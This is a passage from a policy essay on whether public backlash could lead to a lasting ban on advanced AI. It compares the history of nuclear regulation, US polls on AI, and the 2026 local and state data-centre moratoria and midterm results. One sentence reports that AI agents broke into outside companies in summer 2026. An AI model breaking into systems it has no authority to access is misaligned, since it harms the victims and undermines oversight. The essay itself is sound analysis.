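In July the NRC had also proposed to drop ALARA while keeping the dose limits, because the principle can add cost without a measurable safety benefit (NRC, 2026). Trump had asked the agency to reconsider the linear no-threshold model as well, but it found no scientific basis for declaring any dose safe, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). Officials therefore still accepted the science behind the old policy but changed their minds about how much caution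 it justified.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, says the proposal would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money. The NRC is also losing experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that "interns and fellows" would replace them. If a weakened agency misses a serious fault, the correction could itself go too far and provoke another backlash.

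Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025. Swedish voters chose a phase-out in 1980, but Sweden dropped the policy in 2010 and removed its cap of ten reactors in 2023. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 after a referendum, and in 2025 its cabinet approved a bill to allow new ones. Germany is still dismantling its plants, although 59% of Germans in an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD thought the phase-out was wrong.

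American support for nuclear power has fallen and recovered. Gallup measured it at 62% in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who wanted more plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. Companies built very little in 2010, when support was high, so public fear cannot fully explain why American construction stalled.

### Did overshoot correct itself?

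The ADVANCE Act came forty-five years after Three Mile Island, but officials tried to fix part of the problem much earlier. In 1989 the NRC created a combined licence so that companies could settle a reactor's design before construction, and Congress backed the idea in 1992. No company applied for one until 2007. Excessive rules may have done little extra harm for most of those years, because few companies wanted a reactor anyway.

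The recent change came mostly from rising demand. Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) attributes the enthusiasm to growing energy needs, new data centres and support from both parties. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it lost money. European governments also wanted to replace Russian gas and reduce emissions. As with foetal tissue research, restrictions loosened once people who wanted the product pushed for it.

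Better rules did not bring back the lost skills. By the time work began on the two new reactors at Vogtle, many of the engineers and suppliers from the 1970s and 1980s had gone. The first estimate for the reactors was $14 billion, and they cost more than $30 billion. Nuclear policy did improve, but too late for the people who had breathed coal smoke in the meantime, and the industry may need decades more to rebuild its skills.

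### Where AI differs

German officials could close the country's 17 reactors because they knew where each one was and nobody could copy them. No government could find and delete every copy of an openly released AI model. Training the most capable new systems is more like building a reactor, because the training sites are hard to hide. Nuclear-style rules could therefore stop the development of more capable models while older ones continued to spread.

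AI developers also work much faster than reactor builders. A training run takes months, so a company can often adapt to a new rule with its next model instead of tearing out half-built work. But a model released two years late may have no buyers if rivals have kept improving theirs, whereas a reactor that opens two years late can still sell electricity for 60 years. Delay would hurt an AI company more through lost customers than through interest payments, unless the rules delayed its rivals too.

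Consumers barely noticed the missing reactors because coal plants supplied the same electricity. People would notice if a government took away the chatbots they use, but not if it prevented a more advanced system they had never used. Consumer demand is therefore likely to protect existing products better than it protects superintelligence.

Nuclear regulators could also learn from accidents that left most of the world unharmed. After thousands of reactor-years, they had a fair idea of how often reactors fail and how much damage the failures do. There is no such record for superintelligence, and a failure might leave no one alive to revise the rules.

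Finally, electricity is hard to sell across an ocean, so American power companies lost no customers when China built dozens of reactors. AI companies, however, compete worldwide. Governments also see AI as a source of military power. The US Navy kept building reactors for its submarines and aircraft carriers throughout the civilian standstill, and a country that stopped commercial AI development might likewise exempt its armed forces.

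## What surveys show about public opinion of AI

Bostrom raised the possibility of a permanent ban in 2023, on the assumption that public attitudes might keep shifting as fast as they had over the previous year. Pollsters have kept asking Americans the same questions about AI since then, so we can now compare his projection with their results.

### Whether concern kept rising

The most useful survey series is in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Since 2021, Pew has asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The table shows the share of respondents who were more concerned than excited.

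| Survey | All adults | Under 30 | Aged 50 to 64 | All adults, if the 2022–23 rise had continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% | 66% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% | 80% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% | 94% |

The share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points in less than eight months, between a survey taken two weeks after ChatGPT's launch and one the following summer. The last column shows the share if it had kept rising by 14 points each year, which is roughly how Bostrom reasoned. By June 2026, almost everyone would have been more concerned than excited, but the actual share was the same as in 2023. The latest survey covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so chance cannot explain the 42-point gap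 between the projected and actual shares.

The pattern is similar elsewhere. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, describes a sudden shift in attitudes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT arrived, and little change since.

Bostrom told UnHerd that the new alarm about AI came mainly from technical progress, because people had seen how much each GPT model improved on the last. AI has improved far more since then, but overall concern in the United States has not risen with it. Releasing a chatbot that anyone could try seems to have affected concern more than later improvements did.

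Overall concern stayed flat from 2023 to 2026, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults' answers shifted by 16 points in the last two years alone, so their views don't look settled. If they did keep their present views for life, hostility would grow as they replaced older generations.

Other polls show less steady trends. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Extending the 2023 to 2025 trend would have given about 27% for 2026, so extrapolation has been wrong in both directions. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).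 These increases are too large to dismiss, although Pew Research Center found a rise of only two points over about the same period.

### From concern to a ban

Someone can be worried about AI without wanting to ban it permanently. They might instead want slower development, government regulation or a temporary pause. Commentators often treat a poll on one of these opinions as evidence for another.

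More people want AI to slow down than say they are mainly worried about it. In October 2026, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In August 2023, 72% of voters already preferred slowing AI down, according to a list of polls compiled by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026). The questions differed, so the two figures don't prove that the wish for a slowdown has weakened, but they give no sign that it has grown.

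Support for regulation is about as common. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July and found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Only 39% expected AI's effect on the country over the next ten years to be negative, so at least 29% want more regulation without expecting AI to be bad for the country overall. They presumably want AI to be available under better rules, which a ban would prevent.

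A temporary pause is also popular when pollsters describe it favourably. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a summer 2025 survey of 1,509 adults, 67% were in favour and 16% against. Verasight asked about a proposal by "some experts" to pause work on systems able to outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", and gave no reason to oppose it. The condition for ending the pause is also easy to meet, since legislators could do so by passing a law.

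None of these questions was about a permanent ban. Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that more than two-thirds of US voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence completely. Because the proposal combines the two, the result doesn't show how many people would support the ban alone. It also doesn't show whether supporters would want to lift the ban if researchers learned to control superintelligence. The moralisation research found that many opponents would still object if AI were proven safe, but it covered uses such as art and chatbots.

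### How wording changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) provides the clearest test of how wording affects support for a ban. The institute, which researches advanced AI and polls the public about it, asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred a ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. The institute concluded that voters were objecting to leaving AI unregulated more than they were calling for a ban, which seems right. It found a similar but smaller effect for bans on local data centres.

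The option that the institute called a ban was really a pause that would have ended once research proved the new systems safe. Barnett thought developers might never meet that kind of demanding condition. Few of the people who chose this option in an online survey probably considered how long such proof might take.

The other options weren't neutral either. The one for mandatory standards described rules that would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and keep AI under human control, while the one for no regulation placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Some questions offered no alternative. For example, 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control. People tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them, especially ones that sound prudent.

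Two polls for Fox News show how much favourable wording can increase support for slowing AI. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters favoured a "careful" approach over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). A month later, when the question was only about speed, 59% said AI was moving too quickly and 33% thought the pace was right (RealClearPolling, 2026, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*). Opinion is unlikely to have changed by 20 points in a month, so the wording probably explains much of the gap. Similarly, AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reported that 77% of adults wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", a wording that encourages agreement because hardly anyone would oppose getting it right.

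Whether a poll offers a "not sure" option also affects the results. In February 2026, 63% of the 5,119 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) thought AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll. But 16% were not sure, and only 21% thought the pace was right or too slow, compared with 35% in the AP-NORC poll. People without a firm view apparently tend to say the pace is right or too slow when they can't answer "not sure".

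A survey's sponsor seems to affect answers to simple questions less. The AI Policy Institute found 56% of voters more concerned than excited, close to Pew Research Center's 52%, although the Institute recruited from panels of volunteers and offered different middle options. Sponsors influence results more by choosing what to ask. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, reported that two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Specifying that proper safeguards are missing already implies most of that harm. A sponsor who wanted the opposite result could ask whether people would accept slower progress on cancer to satisfy regulators.

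### How much voters care

A large majority's opinion about AI has little effect if its members vote based on other issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll that asked 1,502 registered voters which of 13 issues they cared about. AI came last, although half said it was moving too fast. The poll was for a new group founded by Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. He would presumably have liked AI to rank higher, which makes the result more believable.

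AI may still influence the votes of people who name another issue as their priority. Someone who fears losing a job to a chatbot could well tell a pollster that the economy matters most. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue.

### Why use and hostility rise together

Americans use AI much more than they used to, but their opinion of it has not improved. Pew Research Center found that the share who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though it had changed the question slightly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. In a Quinnipiac University poll (2026), 51% of adults said they had used AI to research topics they were curious about, and most people expected harm from AI.

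People who use AI have a better opinion of it. Among those who had not used it in the past month, 54% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI's effect on the country would be negative and 9% that it would be positive. Among heavy users, 29% gave each answer. Regular use may improve people's opinion, or people who already like AI may use it more.

Even if using AI does win people over, the national figures would change slowly. Among occasional users, 40% expect a negative effect, 14 points lower than among people who never use AI. If a fifth of all adults went from never using AI to using it occasionally, and came to think like other occasional users, the share of all adults expecting a negative effect would fall by only about 3 points (a fifth of 14), which a few bad headlines could easily cancel.

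Many people also think AI helps them but harms society. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 30% of adults said chatbots made them more productive and 5% said less productive. Adults were less negative about AI's effect on themselves (31% negative, 23% positive) than about its effect on society (40% negative, 16% positive). In June, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. A freelance designer might use a chatbot because competitors do, but still wish that nobody had one. Competition would then increase both the designer's use of AI and their resentment of it.

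Young adults fit this explanation best. They use chatbots more than older people do, but 48% of those under 30 expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Gallup found that the share of young adults who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year.

Frequent use also does little to reduce demand for regulation. Some 63% of heavy users told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had regulated AI too little, compared with 71% of non-users. A country where most people use chatbots would therefore be unlikely to ban them, but it could still vote for strict regulation of the companies that make them.

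### Income, party and country

Richer Americans are much more positive about AI. In a 2025 Quinnipiac poll cited by The Korea Times, 60% of people with household incomes above $200,000 thought AI would do them more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, compared with 26% of those with incomes below $50,000.

The gap between the parties depends on the question. Between late May and early June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. Four months later, the figures in the AP-NORC poll were about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. President Trump argued against slowing down between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed him, but the pollsters also use different samples and wording.

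Party loyalty affects answers most when a question mentions the government. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By 2026, with a Republican in the White House, this had changed to 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center. The parties are much closer on specific safety measures. The AI Policy Institute found that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation.

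Differences between countries are larger than any of these. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 85% of respondents in China, 80% in India and 77% in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, as The Korea Times reported. The figure was 38% in the United States and similarly low in Britain, France and the Netherlands. Britain's figure had been 46% in 2023, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026). But the worldwide average rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, so opinion was not all moving in one direction, unlike the stampeding herd that Bostrom imagined.

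Frey, the Oxford economist who compared the Luddites with China's guilds, thinks people's reactions depend on what AI replaces. It competes with doctors and accountants whom people in rich countries can already consult, but it may give a farmer in a poor country his first expert advice. Economic growth explains less, since people in fast-growing Poland and Ireland are less enthusiastic than those in Spain and Italy. Part of the difference between rich and poor countries may also come from the samples. Ipsos surveys people online, and in countries such as India and Indonesia its respondents are more urban and better educated than the general population. Respondents in China may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

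If the differences between countries are real, popular pressure for a worldwide ban would come mainly from rich democracies. Any treaty would also need the support of China, whose public seems to want AI and whose leaders don't have to win elections.

### Whether restriction would satisfy the demand for it

Public opinion might also limit a backlash by itself. In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which signals for heat when a room is cold and stops when it is warm enough. In his model, R = P* − P, where P* is the amount of a policy that people want, P is the amount they already have, and R is their demand for more.

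Suppose voters want a level of AI regulation of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the present level is 20. Their demand for more regulation is then 40. If legislators raise the level to 50, demand drops to 10. If they raise it to 80, demand becomes −20, meaning voters want looser rules.

American opinion on defence spending has followed this pattern. In early 1981 about half of Americans told Gallup that the country spent too little on defence. Within two years, after President Reagan had begun a large build-up, fewer than a fifth said so. If opinion on AI works similarly, a long pause would gradually lose public support.

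The model has weak points when applied to AI. An accident could increase public demand for regulation faster than legislators could respond. People also have to notice and trust a new rule before it satisfies them. Two-thirds of Americans have little or no confidence that their government can regulate AI effectively, so they might keep demanding more regulation whatever the law said. Regulation also would not satisfy opponents who think AI is wrong in itself.

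No AI data yet provide a real test of the model. The closest come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed 1,241 of the same people in both the spring and summer of 2026. Among all respondents, the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%, a change that could be due to chance. But federal rules had hardly tightened in those months, so the model predicts no fall. Researchers could learn more by comparing opinion in Illinois and neighbouring states before and after Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028.

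### From opinion to policy

Polls often count mild and strong support the same. Verasight reported that 67% supported a temporary pause in 2025, 36% strongly and 31% somewhat. Respondents give up nothing by answering "strongly", so a survey can't show who would stop using a useful product, pay more for it or change their vote.

Individual answers are also less stable than national totals. The Annenberg Public Policy Center compared what the same people said in spring and summer about AI's effect on the country. The correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Many people had therefore changed their answers, but changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. These opinions could change quickly if politicians began to argue seriously about AI.

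Governments don't always follow public opinion. In an AI Policy Institute poll, only 16% of voters said they would stop states from regulating AI, yet the House and the White House have both tried to do so. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but because the issue was at the bottom of voters' priorities, he could ignore that disapproval at little political risk.

Even the events of summer 2026 seem to have changed public opinion very little. In a February Pew Research Center survey, 63% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. AI agents then broke into outside companies, and the head of Anthropic called for a slower pace. The share was 64% in an AP-NORC poll in October. But the break-ins did most people no visible harm, so the similar results are weak evidence of what voters would demand after an accident that killed someone.

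## Data-centre moratoria and the 2026 US elections

In 2026, Americans in dozens of places voted on data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. Town voters and state governors halted new ones, often for six months or a year. No government has put superintelligence on a ballot, but these halts are the largest current test of Bostrom's fear that a pause tends to grow.

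Most of the rules apply to sites that use more than a set amount of power. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, can power about 750,000 homes, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). At 25 megawatts, the limit in several Ohio cities, a site therefore uses about as much power as 19,000 homes.

### From town refusals to state pauses

In early April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed only five local measures, in four states. Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted first, deciding by 66% to 34% that the city must get residents' approval before creating any tax district worth $10 million or more. This added a hurdle for developers but did not ban data centres. In June, early results in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban. Its organisers hoped other cities would copy it, as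 Baustin (2026) reported in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*. Some campaigns never reached a vote. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a referendum on tax breaks for a data centre.

Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in April. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it to save a project in the town of Jay, but the project later fell through, according to O'Connor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*.

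In July New York became the first state to pause new large data centres. Its governor, Kathy Hochul, had said in May that she was not talking about "a flat-out moratorium". In June the legislature passed a bill to stop state permits for a year for new sites of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). On 14 July Hochul announced her own pause, for sites of 50 megawatts or more.

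Hochul's order is only a partial moratorium. It suspends certain environmental permits that the state grants at its discretion, but it doesn't affect local permits and exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers the order to the legislature's bill. In late November, Hochul had not yet signed or vetoed the bill, and she had until the end of the year to decide.

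According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), the pause lasts until a state department finishes a study of data centres' environmental effects, and the order sets no deadline for the study. Hochul, however, describes the pause as lasting a year. Like the gain-of-function pause of 2014, it ends when officials complete a process, which can take them years.

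Opposition extended beyond Democratic states. In September, voters in Nottingham, New Hampshire, approved a 12-month moratorium by 1,335 to 143. NHPR's *Nottingham voters overwhelmingly approve moratorium on data centers* (2026) quotes a couple who support opposite parties but agreed on the moratorium. The state's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, has promised to propose a statewide moratorium in her next budget.

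Congress has not passed a national moratorium, which Senator Bernie Sanders called for in December 2025. Shortly before the election, Republicans tried a milder approach with the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have stopped households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. That bill also failed, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

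### A pause that leaked

Texas has far more at stake than New York. Governor Greg Abbott said in 2025 that the state would be the centre of AI development, but in August 2026 he ordered its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre trying to connect to the grid and paused new connections in the meantime. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to halt all data-centre permits until the audit was complete.

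The Texas agency kept working on data-centre permits after Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause. Truthout's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Greg Abbott Ordered a Pause* (2026) describes 35 actions that two watchdog groups found in public records from the weeks after the order. The agency had fast-tracked 14 permits or assigned engineers to them, approved stormwater plans for 11, certified emissions estimates for seven and issued public notice of three. Abbott's office replied that the pause covered approving permits, not processing them.

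That defence did not fit the stormwater approvals. One of the groups, Public Citizen, counted at least 16 permits the agency had issued since the order, including some for major sources of air pollution. On 19 and 20 October the agency and Abbott's spokesman denied that there were any such permits. Texas Public Radio's *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits* (2026) reported that the agency said a day later that it had suspended the permits and shut down its automated filing system, so that staff could check every application by hand. The simplest explanation is that nobody had changed the routine procedures to match the governor's letter.

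Abbott lost his seat on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had said his pause existed "in name only". About two weeks later the agency resumed issuing permits. Abbott's office had told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on communities, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects, but was not due to present its full findings until 10 December. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports.

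The Texas pause failed in the opposite way from what Bostrom fears. Officials did not fully enforce it, then treated its exit condition as met before the audit's results were public. The pause could still return in a stronger form, since Hinojosa has promised an immediate moratorium when she takes office in January, lasting until legislators write stricter rules.

### The main halts compared

The table shows where the main halts stood in early December 2026.

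| Where and when | What it stops | Length | Purpose | What would end it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, July | Some state permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more | A year, according to the governor | Study the effects and set standards | Completion of the study | In force; a wider bill is pending |
| Texas, September | State environmental permits | Not fixed | Audit power, water and local effects | Completion of the audit | Officials issued permits anyway, then lifted the halt in November |
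| Nottingham, New Hampshire, September | All data-centre development | 12 months | Study land use, environment and town finances | Expiry | In force; new zoning could make it permanent |
| Seven Maine towns, November | New data centres, in Wells only large ones | 180 days | Time to write rules | Expiry, unless renewed | In force |
| One Kansas measure, November | Sites using over 100,000 gallons of water a day | 10 years | Restrict heavy water users | Expiry or a public vote | Approved |
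| Eleven Ohio cities and villages, November | Large sites in eight, all sites in three | Permanent | Prevent higher bills, noise and water use | Usually another local vote | Approved |

None of these halts has been renewed yet, mostly because none has reached its end date, but the number of places that have one has grown. Some of this was deliberate copying. Nine Ohio communities used wording modelled on a proposed statewide ban, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026).

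### What voters decided in November

Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, according to the most widely quoted count. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, is among the sources that give this figure. Other trackers counted 45 or 47 measures, presumably because they disagreed about what to include, but they also found that the industry lost nearly everywhere.

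Neither Ohio nor Maine held a statewide vote on a data-centre ban or moratorium, although a Talking Points Memo article listed "the outright ban on data center construction in Ohio" and "a 180-day moratorium on data centers in Maine" among the results, which makes both sound statewide. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists each result in that state. Excluding recalls of local officials, there were 21 measures in 18 communities. Eleven were bans, and eight of those applied only to sites above a size limit, usually 25 megawatts.

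The other ten were milder. Voters in Wilmington reversed four decisions to rezone land near a proposed data centre. Grove City will hold a citywide vote on any very large development. The village of Perry will make developers post a bond backing their promises of jobs and tax revenue before they get any tax breaks. Two townships set up a zoning review. Monroeville's vote was only advisory. Ashville's voters rejected an agreement with one developer.

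WVXU reported unofficial counts that county election boards still had to certify. The 11 bans won between 61% and 82% of the vote, so certification is very unlikely to overturn them. The closest result, 53% for a zoning review in Sprigg township, is less secure.

In Maine, individual towns adopted the 180-day moratoria. Budion, in *Several Maine towns approve data center moratoriums on local ballots*, gives counts of 5,818 to 1,282 in Wells and 578 to 182 in Peru, which match the percentages O'Connor reported. The two disagree about North Berwick, which voted on a permanent ban. O'Connor says it passed with 78%, while Budion says it failed by 738 votes to 1,698. If Budion is right, the industry won in more than one place.

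The one vote that everybody counts as a win for data-centre supporters was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of roughly 800 people where a large data centre was already under construction. About three-quarters of voters rejected a measure that would have required public hearings on large industrial projects. The mayor and the chamber of commerce had campaigned against it. Thornton and Ford (2026), in *US midterms*, quote the organiser as saying that, given the town's ballot wording, "even I would've voted no".

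A statewide ban in Ohio is still a proposal. The group Conserve Ohio first aimed for the 2026 ballot and now hopes to hold a 2027 vote on a constitutional amendment banning data centres of more than 25 megawatts. It needs signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the latest governor's race. High turnout in November raised that requirement from about 413,000 to more than 459,000, and the group had roughly 150,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

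Supporters of many of the local bans also give up little. O'Connor notes that most Maine towns acted before anyone had proposed a data centre, often in places unlikely ever to attract one. Some voters learned of the question only when they reached the polls. In Ohio, projects that already have permits will largely go ahead. Towns that have been offered money face a harder choice. Piqua's voters banned large sites and removed three city commissioners who had approved a project for Meta.

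The size limits have the same flaw as the old American ban on supersonic flight, which restricted speed when the problem was noise. Residents mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution, but a 25-megawatt limit would also block a large site that was quiet, used little water and paid for its own power. Perry's bond and noise rules address these complaints more directly and would allow such a site to open.

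### How much of this is about AI

The Talking Points Memo article, by a team of survey researchers, reports their August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults. It found that 65% opposed data centres in their own community, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. The researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
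| Lower quality of life | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Higher utility costs | 10% |

Most opponents gave reasons other than distrust of AI. If these are shares of everyone surveyed, and only opponents gave reasons, about a fifth of opponents (13 out of 65) cited distrust; if they are shares of opponents alone, about an eighth did. The one person quoted for distrusting AI wanted it regulated and proven safe before companies deployed it on a massive scale, rather than rejecting it outright.

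Written answers show what comes to mind first, so they may understate hostility to AI. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may mention water because that is a more respectable objection at a planning meeting. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of being replaced. Data centres are among the few parts of the AI industry that people can see from the road, and almost the only part a town can refuse.

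People can also oppose a nearby data centre and still use AI. Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults use chatbots. Since 65% oppose a local data centre, at least 14% must do both (49 + 65 − 100). Angela Huffman, who campaigned for the ban in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she does not oppose AI in general, only the way the industry treats local communities. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* editorial that similarly concluded that voters were "demanding better terms".

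Some organisers want to stop data-centre construction altogether rather than negotiate better terms. Austin Baurichter of Conserve Ohio told WVXU that he did not want another shovelful of dirt moved for a data centre anywhere in the world, and that he would give up part of his internet connection to stop it. People like him could have disproportionate influence because they draft the ballot measures. Neighbours worried about electricity bills may sign a petition for a permanent constitutional ban when they would have been content with lower rates.

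### Whether data centres decided races

Democrats made large gains in November and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. All three states are hubs of data-centre construction, and the winners had taken a hard line on it. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that the question also covered AI, so the 56% who chose one of these answers may include people who were thinking of jobs or children's safety.

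Other polls make the issue look much smaller. In October, Quinnipiac University asked likely voters in New York what mattered most in choosing a governor. Only 2% named AI data centres, compared with 22% for the economy and 19% for the cost of living, although Hochul had put her moratorium at the centre of her campaign. Both polls can be accurate, because a voter can call several issues crucial when asked about each but can name only one as the most important. Some people who named the cost of living were probably thinking of their electricity bills.

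Even 2% could decide a close race. In Ohio's Senate election, the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who had called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", won by 50% to 45.1%. If the race had otherwise been tied, about one voter in 40 switching from Husted to Brown would have produced that margin. But most people who care strongly about data centres may already have been Democrats, and only those who would otherwise have voted for Husted or stayed at home can have changed the result. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, cautioned against attributing the Senate result directly to the issue, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

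The August survey offers some evidence of an effect. Opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and this association remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. But Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, and people who already planned to vote Democratic may have adopted that position as a result.

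Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had a record of favouring rapid AI adoption. This is evidence of a backlash against AI only if Republicans who kept their seats had a different record. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on Newsweek's five-point scale of support for data centres, while Democrats averaged 1.97, so supporters of data centres would lose seats in any year when voters turned against Republicans, whatever the reason.

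A national swing against the president's party explains more of the results than data centres do. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked above data centres in exit polls. Republicans lost House seats in at least eight states, from Colorado to New Jersey. Abbott lost in Texas even though he had adopted the popular position on permits, perhaps because voters did not believe him. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group with partners in the AI industry, dismissed talk of a "data center election" as wishful thinking. He has an interest in saying so, but the polls mostly support the view that data centres were not the main cause. Data centres probably added to Democratic gains and may have tipped a few close contests.

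Politicians' beliefs about what decided the election may affect policy more than what actually decided it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Week, predicted a "tsunami" of new rules. But the first attempt after the vote, a 638-page Illinois bill on data centres' use of energy and water, stalled again in the Democratic-controlled legislature in early December. CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026) describes a dispute among environmental groups, labour unions and the industry over matters such as diesel generators. The bill's House sponsor said "everything" was left to resolve.

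### From blocked sites to slower AI

A local ban can fail to slow AI in three ways: the company might not have built the site anyway, it might build the site elsewhere in time, or the lost computing power might not have contributed to better models.

Many proposed sites would never have opened. New York's grid operator had requests for about 12 gigawatts of new demand by May, enough to power 9 million homes, roughly as many as the state has. More than 8 gigawatts of that joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Developers often apply in several places and build in only one, so the loss from blocking a queue is much smaller than the queue itself.

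Companies can also move. The data-centre operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment to other states. Harwood got its data centre after the developer, Applied Digital, first considered nearby Fargo. A councillor said that if Harwood's voters had approved their measure, the company might have tried to take its land out of the town. Harwood would then have lost the tax revenue but still had the data centre next to it.

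A hypothetical example shows how much the delay from local bans depends on whether developers can build elsewhere. Suppose the country's computing capacity for AI would double in a year, from 100 units to 200. Local bans block 20 of the 100 new units, and developers build 15 of those elsewhere on schedule. Capacity reaches 195, which is about two weeks behind schedule at that rate of growth. If developers could not move any of the 20, the delay would be about eight weeks. A national halt that stopped all 100 would delay growth by a full year, or more if construction took time to restart.

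The effect of local bans would accumulate if they blocked the same share every year. It would also grow as the remaining sites filled up, since a large data centre needs a powerful grid connection as well as a willing town. This makes Texas especially important, because ERCOT's audit covered 465 projects and the largest gas power plants proposed in the state are meant to supply data centres. If Hinojosa imposes a strict moratorium and Ohio bans large sites, developers may struggle to find enough replacement sites.

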